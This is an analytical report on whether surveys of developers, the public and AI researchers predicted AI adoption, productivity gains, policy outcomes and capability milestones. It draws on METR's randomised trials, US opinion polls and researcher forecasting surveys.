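Developers' plans predicted their use of AI tools better than an assumption of no change every time. They did slightly worse than a straight-line trend in 2025 and much better in 2026, when use was running out of room to grow. A straight line is a poor comparison that close to 100 percent, and a sensible forecaster would have used an S-shaped curve, which slows as it nears the top. The number of users per non-user had roughly doubled each year, from 0.8 to 1.6 to 3.7, and another rise of the same proportion would put use at 89 percent in 2026. That is still 6 points too high, so the plans did contain information that the trend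 lacked.

But it happened once, in a year when the survey question changed. According to Our World in Data, the question had been about AI tools "in your development process". In 2026 it was about tools or agents "in your role at work", and respondents were given a list to tick. The new wording and format may explain some of the slowdown.

Developers' plans underestimated their use of agents, the newest kind of tool. In 2025, 31 percent of respondents used agents at work and 17 percent planned to. By April 2026, use had reached 59 percent, according to Stack Overflow (2026). Even if everyone who planned to use agents had started, at least 11 points of that total would have to come from people who had expected to stay with simpler tools or had no plans to use agents. The April poll was smaller and reached a different mix of people, which could account for part of the gap. Firms' plans were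 also too low in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's randomised trial

The surveys can't show whether developers judge the tools correctly, because they don't measure the respondents' work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) did measure it, in a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects, software whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

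Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could pick any tool, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens, submitted the finished code for review by the project's other contributors, and reported how long each task had taken, including the time spent on changes reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

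METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI, so the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard, and any difference in time is an effect of the tools. METR also used the developers' forecasts as a measure of each task's difficulty to reduce noise. The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
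| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI made the developers 19 percent slower. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20 percent. The outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', though the experts had a detailed description of the study and some worked at leading AI companies. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that these experts were 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts. The developers, economists and machine-learning experts all overestimated how much AI would help, and a forecast of no difference would have been closer than any of theirs.

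The developers also supplied the measured times, logging them task by task. They misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe for a task done only once.

The study had only 16 developers, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent. The developers were also working on code they knew extremely well, in projects with strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown and found evidence that five of them did. They warn that the result doesn't mean AI is useless in other settings, or that later models won't speed up these same developers.

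Earlier trials on tasks chosen by the experimenters found that AI saved time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, programmers recruited online built a very basic web server 56 percent faster with the tool but estimated their gain at only about 35 percent. Impressions of speed can evidently be too high or too low, and the kind of task seems to matter a great deal.

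### What later studies found

The 19 percent figure is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much since early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the new recruits, it estimates a 4 percent cut, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase.

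METR regards these numbers as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour probably also hurt recruitment. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Losing the tasks where AI helps most makes its benefit look smaller, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

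The original group believed AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. That was wrong in the spring of 2025 but may have become roughly right for some of them by the end of the year. Any match would be luck, because the developers were describing work they had just finished with tools that were slowing them down.

In early 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable their work had become (METR, 2026). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. These gains are much larger than those METR measured in its own trials, and METR gives several reasons to doubt them. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed took part. Its own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people said their work was at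 least ten times as valuable by two or more measures. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

Other recent studies have compared what developers report with what they produce:

- *Evolving with AI* (2026) sets survey answers beside logs from code editors. Of the developers surveyed, 82.3 percent said AI had made them more productive. In the logs, AI users' typing grew by 587 characters a month and non-users' by 75. The two agree on direction, though typing more is a crude sign of getting more done.
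- *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of productivity claims, finds self-reports and vendors' figures at the top of the range and independent measurements at the bottom, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. One company in the review is an exception. Its staff reported a 50 percent gain, while the number of code changes it accepted per engineer per day rose by 67 percent.
- *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents at Microsoft, notes that earlier work using records of actual AI use found increases in accepted code changes of anywhere from a few percent to over 60 percent.

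The largest measured change comes from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies researchers' total effective output more than doubled, provided that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. If Kwa is right, someone at a leading AI company who reported being "twice as productive" in 2026 may not have been exaggerating.

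Some studies find a gap between developers' perceptions and measured results, while others find no gap or a reversed one, and its size is hard to estimate. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so part of the difference between them is probably due to comparing older and newer tools. As far as METR knows, only its first trial collected both kinds of data from the same developers on the same measure.

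### Why a tool can feel faster than it is

Developers can easily mistake less effort for less time. Describing a change to an AI and reading the result takes less concentration than writing the code, so an hour of it may feel shorter. A developer in METR's second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is a difference in comfort as well as speed.

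Developers also tend to forget the time they spend waiting for AI. In a hypothetical example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, the developer spends 5 minutes writing instructions, 20 minutes waiting in short stretches, and 45 minutes checking and repairing the result. The total is 70 minutes, 17 percent longer than by hand. A developer who forgets the waiting remembers 50 minutes and reports being 17 percent faster. By late 2025, developers often did other work while they waited, and some told METR that they could no longer easily say how long a task had taken.

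Developers also remember the hard cases, such as a bug they had spent two days on before the AI fixed it in ten minutes, or an afternoon lost to a wrong answer that sounded confident. They may overrate or underrate the tools depending on which case they recall first.

Estimates of productivity also depend on what they count. *AIDev* (2026) cites research in which the share of AI suggestions developers accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than measures of output were. Developers also use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard for some data. Doing this by hand would have taken far longer, but the dashboard wasn't very important, so the researcher can truthfully report an enormous speed-up on work of little value. Epoch AI has estimated how long AI-assisted code would have taken people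 to write, and it treats its results as an upper limit on the time saved because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something different.

### A fair report on today's tools

A defender of the surveys can reply that opinions of a tool were never meant as forecasts. In 2025, 66 percent of respondents complained of AI solutions that were almost right but not quite, and 45 percent said that debugging AI-written code took more time. METR measured a slowdown at about the same time. The complaints described that year's tools well, and more accurately than the experts' forecasts did, but they soon went out of date. Their usefulness to a forecaster depends on the outcome being forecast.

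One forecast of developers' own productivity does have a date. The median respondent to METR's survey put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times its value without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. An increase equal to the previous year's would give 2.7 times, so they expect the gains to slow a little. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would show whether they predicted their own later impressions. Only an experiment or a record of their output could show whether those impressions were right.

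The spread of AI tools doesn't depend only on developers' approval. Employers choose tools for their staff, as Microsoft did when it rolled out agents in early 2026, and people who worry about the tools use them anyway. In 2025, 87 percent of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of agents, and use nearly doubled by the following April. Developers' use of AI was a better early signal than their opinions. Their heavy use in 2023 came before a large rise among businesses in general, though this is a single case and couldn't have been used to predict how fast other businesses would follow.

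Developers' opinions are least useful for forecasting later model capability. The survey asks how well AI tools handle complex tasks. Excluding people who don't use AI for such tasks or don't know, 36 percent rated the tools good at them in both 2024 and 2025, while the share rating them bad rose from 43 to 48 percent. General indexes of AI capability increased throughout this period. One likely reason for the mismatch is that developers give better tools harder work, so their standard for "complex" rises as the models improve. The ratings may therefore be accurate each year without showing progress.

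When the survey asked about the future, it asked about developers' own work. In 2023, 77 percent expected writing code with AI to be somewhat or very different within a year, an answer consistent with almost any outcome.

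## Public attitudes to AI

Pollsters regularly ask American adults how they feel about AI, though about half of them never use a chatbot. Most developers, by contrast, use the tools they rate. The public's answers could still help to forecast adoption and policy, since the respondents are also potential users and voters.

### What the polls ask

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American polls about AI for Our World in Data. In each poll, more people answered negatively than positively. Roser included only polls that choose their respondents at random, because polls open to anyone can be badly wrong. One open poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked a random sample the same question, 3 percent agreed.

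The polls differ a lot on the size of the gap. The table shows the latest figures from three of the pollsters, along with two further questions that Pew asked in February 2026. The sources are McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026); Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026); Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026); and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

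| Pollster and month | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% | 37% | 9% | −43 |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% | −30 |
| Pew, February | Impact on society over 20 years? | 40% | 31% | 16% | −24 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 53% | no such option | 34% | −19 |
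| Pew, February | Impact on you personally over 20 years? | 31% | 27% | 23% | −8 |

The balance score is always negative, but it ranges from −8 to −43. Most of that difference is between questions that the same pollster asked four months apart.

Offering a middle option makes a big difference to poll results. Gallup and Quinnipiac ask nearly the same question, but only Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. If the two samples held the same views, then on Quinnipiac's question the 52 percent who chose Gallup's middle option would split into 14 points for harm, 25 for good and 13 with no opinion. So people in the middle seem to lean towards AI, which a poll with a middle option hides. The comparison is rough because Quinnipiac asks about respondents' own lives, and Pew's two February questions suggest that people are less gloomy about themselves than about society.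 Quinnipiac also interviews by telephone, which may produce more positive answers, as it seemed to do in the Michigan survey.

Random selection doesn't remove every problem either. Pew's February poll had a cumulative response rate of 3 percent, after accounting for everyone who declined to join its panel or later dropped out. Pew weights the answers by age, education, party and much else, but weighting can't correct the results if people who join survey panels see technology differently from otherwise similar people who don't.

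### Worry and use, year by year

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021, and has tracked the use of ChatGPT since 2023.

| Year | More concerned | More excited | Heard a lot about AI | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | no data | not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 26% | just released |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 33% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 40% | 23% |
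| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 48% | 44% |

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023. Fewer than one adult in five had tried ChatGPT by then, so most of the newly worried can't have been reacting to their own experience of it. Use of ChatGPT has more than doubled since, while worry has hardly changed, so it would have been wrong to read the rise as a sign that Americans would stay away from AI.

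A straight-line extrapolation predicted ChatGPT use very well over the same period. Use rose by 11 points between early 2024 and early 2025, and another 11 would have put it at 45 percent in 2026, one point above the actual figure. The real growth was probably a little faster than the table suggests, because Pew used to ask whether people had ever used ChatGPT and now asks whether they use it, which leaves out those who tried it and stopped. Either way, sentiment data could have improved the forecast only a little.

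In Gallup's surveys, the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Pew's measure changed by 2 points or less in each of those periods. A forecaster relying on Gallup would have expected adoption to speed up and then slow down, while one relying on Pew would have expected its pace to stay the same.

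According to McClain and Park, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57 percent of people under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of older people. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on surveys in April, August and November 2025, found that adults aged 45 to 59 were quickly catching up with younger adults in AI use. So worry may have fallen among the middle-aged as their use rose, while the young grew more worried but kept using AI.

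### Do optimistic countries adopt faster?

Attitudes to AI and use of it correspond more closely in comparisons between countries. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, plots trust in AI against the share of workers who intentionally use it at work. India and Nigeria rank highest on both measures, while the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany rank low.

Age and income could produce this pattern even if trust had no effect. India and Nigeria have young populations, and young people use AI more. Both countries are also poorer, and international surveys of workers often reach mainly people with internet access, who in a poor country are unusually well educated. The plot may partly compare young professionals in Lagos and Bangalore with a fairly typical cross-section of German employees.

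The link between positive attitudes to AI and its use is weaker among rich countries, which differ less in income and age. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 fewer than 25 percent of workers used generative AI at work in Italy, Canada and Japan, compared with about 40 percent or more in the United States, Ireland, Britain and Australia. Japan fits the pattern, since its people are consistently among the least likely to agree with positive statements about AI. The United States is an exception because its workers are among the heaviest users but its public is gloomy about AI.

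A fair test would compare trust in one year with growth in use over the next few, across countries with similar incomes and ages. Nobody seems to have published one. The attitude data exist, since Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* draws on the company's fifth annual survey, which covers 32 countries. The test still lacks a measure of use that is equally consistent across countries and years.

### Attitudes and a person's later use

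*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) compared students' reported use of AI at one American college with the tone of what they wrote about it. Nearly 100 percent of the students with positive views had used AI, as had between 83 and 92 percent of those with negative views. A forecaster who assumed that students with negative views would not use AI would have been wrong about most of them.

Attitudes may also matter less as a technology spreads. In a survey of professional coaches, *Augmenting Coaching with GenAI* (2025) found that attitudes strongly predicted use among coaches who thought AI had made little impact so far, but made no significant difference among those who thought its impact was already large. If that holds elsewhere, polls would have been most useful for forecasting adoption in about 2023, before there was enough data to make such forecasts.

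Both studies surveyed people only once, so, like the developer surveys, they can't separate cause from effect. To do that, researchers have to change some people's beliefs and see what they do next.

For *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), the economists Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers with Statistics Denmark, which can write to every Dane's official digital mailbox. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they invited 100,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, and 29 percent responded. The workers judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time needed for each of six tasks typical of their job. A randomly chosen group then saw experts' judgments of the same tasks next to their own. Two weeks later, the economists asked everyone what they had used.

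The information closed about 15 percent of the gap between the workers' beliefs and the experts', and more than half of that shift remained two weeks later. But the informed workers were no more likely to have used ChatGPT.

That result is evidence against the idea that use follows beliefs closely, but a modest effect remains possible. Before the experiment, a worker who thought ChatGPT could speed up an extra 10 percent of their tasks was only about 2 percentage points more likely to intend to use it. On that basis, use should have changed by about a fifth as much as beliefs did, and an effect that small is within the study's margin of error.

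Intentions predicted use no better. The information made women more likely to say they would use ChatGPT, but it had no significant effect on whether they did. Fifty-five percent of all participants signed up for a sheet explaining how to use ChatGPT in their job, and 18 percent eventually clicked on it.

The workers' explanations suggest why opinion predicted so little. Among those who thought ChatGPT could halve the time for a task but didn't plan to use it, 43 percent said they needed training and 35 percent said their employer restricted it. Fewer than 10 percent cited fear of losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology. Employers have since changed course, and *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that most of those in the exposed occupations now have chatbot initiatives. In early 2024, a forecaster would probably have learned more from Danish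 managers' rules on chatbots than from their staff's feelings about them.

Few studies follow the same people for longer. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues surveyed a sample of Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025 about their use of generative AI and attitudes to it, and are still analysing the answers. Their data could show whether people who grew more positive in one survey used AI more in the next.

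Pew has also collected a forecast that it could check fairly soon. In February 2026, 49 percent of adults used chatbots. Of the rest, 5 percent thought it highly likely that they would start within 12 months, and 16 percent thought it somewhat likely. If both groups start and nobody stops, about 60 percent of adults will use chatbots in February 2027. If only the first group starts, about 52 percent will. The trend also points to about 60 percent, since use rose by 16 points in the 18 months before the poll, though Pew changed the question during that time. A result well above 60 percent would mean that many of the roughly seven in ten non-users who said they were unlikely to start did so anyway, as some businesses apparently did in the autumn of 2026.

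### Heavier users are more afraid

Experience with AI doesn't seem to reassure people about their jobs. Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026, and asked for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent overall, 25 percent among people who used AI at work, and 18 percent among those who didn't.

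Among users, an extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with a probability 3.2 points higher, even when comparing workers of similar background in the same broad occupation. Nearly half of the less fearful users wrote with AI, compared with about a third of the more fearful ones, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Hartley and colleagues think that workers learn what AI can replace by watching it do the central parts of their job. In a February 2024 survey reported on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, the relatively few people who had tried generative AI were gloomier about jobs and inequality than those who had not.

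If using AI changes how people feel about it in this way, worry follows adoption and can't forecast it. That would fit the rise in concern among the under-30s, but not the jump in 2023, which came before most people had used chatbots. Fear could also lead to more use, since workers who fear being replaced have a reason to practise with AI. Hartley and colleagues drew a new sample for each wave, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

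Workers' fears of losing their jobs to AI have a mixed record. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to it, but workers surveyed in March 2026 were asked about the period up to March 2028. Workers are quite good at judging their ordinary risk of losing a job. In 2024 they put the chance of losing it for any reason within a year at 13 percent on average, and the most recent measured rate was 16 percent. However, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) report in *AI and Worker Well-Being* that Finnish workers' fear of replacement by technology stayed stable between 2018 and 2023, while AI advanced rapidly, and did not predict who later changed jobs or left work.

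### Does policy follow opinion?

The classic test of whether policy follows opinion is *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* by the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983). They collected 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which Americans' answers to a repeated policy question had changed significantly, and checked whether and how policy had changed by a year after the last poll. Policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43 percent of the cases, in the opposite direction in 22 percent, and not at all in 33 percent. The few remaining cases were unclear.

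When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. The match was closer when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. Opinion therefore gives forecasters a limited advantage. Always predicting that policy would follow opinion would have been right 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for always predicting no change.

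The sociologist Paul Burstein argued in 2006 that even such estimates are too high, because pollsters ask about issues that already have the public's attention, which are the ones where politicians have most reason to listen. Page later became more doubtful too. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and found that the average citizen's views had almost no effect once they accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in 2017 that the middle class and the rich agree on about nine proposals in ten. This dispute over who has influence matters less to a forecaster, because a poll of everyone is a fair guide to what the rich want.

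Gilens and Page also found that when 80 percent of the public supported a change, the government made it within four years only about 43 percent of the time. In September 2026, 86 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. This question is better than most because it mentions a drawback. Based only on that number and the historical record, a forecaster should put the chance of such a law by 2030 at a little under one half.

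If most people favour regulation every year, their support also can't explain why a law passes in one year and not another. Changes in opinion would be more informative, but some of them are partisan. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the figure fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats. The presidency had changed parties in between, and as with consumer sentiment, much of the movement probably reflects which party held it.

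### Data centres and the midterms

On 3 November 2026, some voters decided AI policy directly, through local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 such measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

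National polls had pointed in this direction. In June, 44 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, though Ipsos describes them in one place as strongly opposed and in another as strongly or somewhat opposed. In May, only 27 percent thought that AI data centres would contribute significantly to growth and jobs in their community. But a forecaster who applied the 44 percent figure town by town would have expected a much more even result. The measures were on the ballot in places where people were already arguing over data centres, so the voters there were not typical.

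Data centres are the strongest example of public opinion predicting AI policy, and also the easiest, because answering a poll about them is almost the same as voting on them. Opposition to them is weaker evidence of attitudes to AI in general, because opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution, and someone who uses a chatbot every day can object to all three.

Observers differ on how much AI mattered in the congressional elections held the same day, in which the Democrats won both houses. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity costs and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says AI did not seem to decide votes except in some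 local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly.

The two accounts are compatible if candidates talked about AI because voters were worried, but voters chose mainly on other grounds. Transformer also considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before the election, though it would still need President Trump's signature. If that is right, the chance of a law rose sharply in a year when Pew's measure of concern rose by 2 points. A forecaster needed to know who would control Congress, which polls about AI could not have shown. The polls may be more useful for forecasting what a new law will contain. In Roser's figures, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans are more concerned than excited, so worry is common in both parties.

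### Enthusiasm and capability

Between 2021 and 2026, the share of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 18 to 9 percent, while AI systems improved greatly. Enthusiasm therefore moved in the opposite direction to technical progress.

Rising concern about AI isn't a reliable sign of progress either, because better AI can make people more or less concerned. A model that can do an accountant's work is exciting to a small business owner and alarming to an accountant. People can also become more worried about electricity bills, scams or their children's homework without any change in what the best models can do. Most of the rise in concern happened in a single year, but AI capabilities kept improving every year after that.

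Even when surveys ask directly about AI's ability, the answers change slowly. Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks worse than people, about as well or better. The share answering "worse" fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. For hiring recommendations it hardly changed. On every task Gallup asked about in both years, Americans on the whole still thought AI did worse than people.

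Public opinion could slow AI progress by making it harder for developers to raise money or to build the data centres they need to train and run larger models. The November votes are an early example. But so far the opposition is local, and a company that loses a vote in one town can apply in another.

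## Dated predictions of AI progress by the public, researchers and forecasters

A few surveys ask people what AI will be able to do and by when, rather than how they feel about it. Enough of those dates have now passed, or come close, to compare the answers with what happened.

### The public's dates

In 2018 GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI defined the term as machines that perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person does, excluding work that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. The median respondent gave a 54 percent chance by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068.

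AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061. When GovAI combined the public's answers using the same method used for the researchers' answers, the public's date for a 50 percent chance was 2026, 35 years earlier. The researchers were given a stricter definition, under which machines had to beat all humans at all tasks, but GovAI doubted that this could explain so large a gap. The computer scientist Toby Walsh found a smaller gap in the same direction, with a median date of 2061 among experts and 2039 among readers of a news article about AI.

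The 2026 date was too early. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, but no system does almost all paid work better than a typical worker, and AI falls furthest short in manual jobs. The public's 2028 forecast has two years left, but at 54 percent it is too close to even to score very well or very badly. Its Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.21 if such machines exist by then and 0.29 if they don't, while a forecast of 10 percent would score 0.81 or 0.01.

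Many people also say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. A quarter of GovAI's respondents put the chance by 2028 at 30 percent or less and another quarter at 70 percent or more, which doesn't suggest much shared knowledge. People with degrees in computing or engineering gave a median of 50 percent, close to everyone else's.

A later survey seems to show the opposite attitude. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 Swedes in 2024 whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only 28.4 percent said it ever would, and most of those thought it was more than 20 years away. But the question was yes-or-no, so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would answer no, as with firms' plans to use AI. This may explain some of the difference between the Swedes and the Americans. The Swedes'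 answers were also hard to reconcile, since 33.9 percent expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, a larger share than expected machines as capable as people.

### Researchers' milestones

The 2061 date comes from a survey that Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, ran in 2016 among 352 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace also asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each of 32 specific tasks. In 2022 she asked a mostly new group of researchers the same questions with the same wording. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander had three judges grade the answers up to 2023. The table gives some of the median dates.

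| Task for AI | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
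| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | by 2026 |

By 2023, the 2016 researchers' forecasts looked good. They had predicted six tasks too early and six too late, and only one result, Angry Birds, fell outside their 90 percent range. The 2022 researchers did far worse. AI achieved nine of the tasks earlier than they expected and none later, and for eight of those nine they had given less than a 10 percent chance that it would happen so soon.

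AI had already done some of those tasks when the 2022 researchers answered. A program beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but their median prediction for that task was 2027. The question may have confused people, who could reasonably assume that the task hadn't been done yet. Alexander found a fairer check in five tasks that the judges credited to ChatGPT. The researchers had expected those tasks to take between four and ten years, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed.

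Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a stock number of years instead of estimating a date. Someone who thinks a task is hard but not hopeless says "six years" no matter when they are asked. The two surveys were six years apart, and the predicted date for the median task moved three years later. The habit did little harm in 2016, when moderately hard tasks were five to ten years away, but it produced large errors in 2022, when several of them were months away. The 2016 group's success may therefore have been partly luck.

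The way a question is asked also changes the predicted date. In 2016, researchers asked when AI would have a 50 percent chance of passing an image classification test said 2020, while those asked for its chance of passing by 2026 also said 50 percent. They predicted machines that could do every task by 2061, but machines that could do every occupation only by 2138. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in a 2019 survey of 296 researchers. Respondents given a probability and asked for a date expected human-level AI much sooner than those given a date and asked for a probability. The 2019 group also brought forward its date for AI writing a bestselling novel from 2059 to 2034, but hardly changed its date for human-level AI.

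Grace's third survey, in late 2023, included 2,778 researchers. They gave at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch and would download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Coding agents can now do both, so these forecasts were also too late, though by less than the mathematics forecasts.

The theorem-proving predictions have turned out to be the least accurate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026), a result well beyond what most papers in a top journal achieve. The dates predicted by researchers were at least 11 years too late in the 2022 survey and at least 40 years too late in the 2016 survey, so the 2016 survey no longer looks as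 balanced as it did when Alexander graded it.

### Judging AI by what is hard for people

The researchers expected AI to master Angry Birds and laundry decades before research mathematics, which matches how difficult people find these tasks. Among the tasks in the 2022 survey, the correlation between the expected and actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

The economists Dreyfuss and Raux tested this kind of mistake directly in *Human Learning about AI* (2025). They argue that people judge AI by the rules they use to judge each other. With people, failing an easy problem and solving a hard one are both very informative. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong solver gets 98 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 80 percent and 10 percent. If the stranger fails an easy problem, the chance that they are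 strong drops from 50 to 9 percent. If they fail a hard one, it drops only to 31 percent, and if they solve a hard one, it rises to 86 percent.

Predicting an AI's performance from what people find hard fails if different problems are hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how many people got each one wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82 percent right and people got 67 percent, but its successes had no relation to how hard people found the problems. Dreyfuss and Raux then paid participants to predict either ChatGPT's answers or those of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as in their predictions for a person. They also lowered their estimate of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail a problem that is easy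 for people than after seeing it fail a hard one.

The error changed what participants did as well as what they believed. In a second experiment, people made 60 choices between a human and an AI for two sorts of problem. Humans got 78 percent of the first sort right and 23 percent of the second, while the AI got 66 percent of both. The best plan was to choose the human for the first sort and the AI for the second. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 55 percent of participants ended up following that plan, and 34 percent gave the AI both sorts. When the economists presented it as a "black box", 73 percent ended up following the plan and 15 percent gave the AI both sorts.

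Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice, though most of its answers were very useful. When asked which car seat to buy, the chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or, more strangely, recommend baby food. Parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39 percent of them asked for a link to it afterwards, compared with 49 percent of those who saw the more natural kind.

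These participants were members of the public judging a system that already existed, so applying the result to researchers' forecasts is a guess. The researchers' optimism about games could also have come from DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players two months before the 2016 survey opened in May. Respondents may have felt sure that other games would follow. But judging tasks by how hard they are for humans would explain the errors in both directions, and it would push most respondents the same way, so surveying more people wouldn't remove the error.

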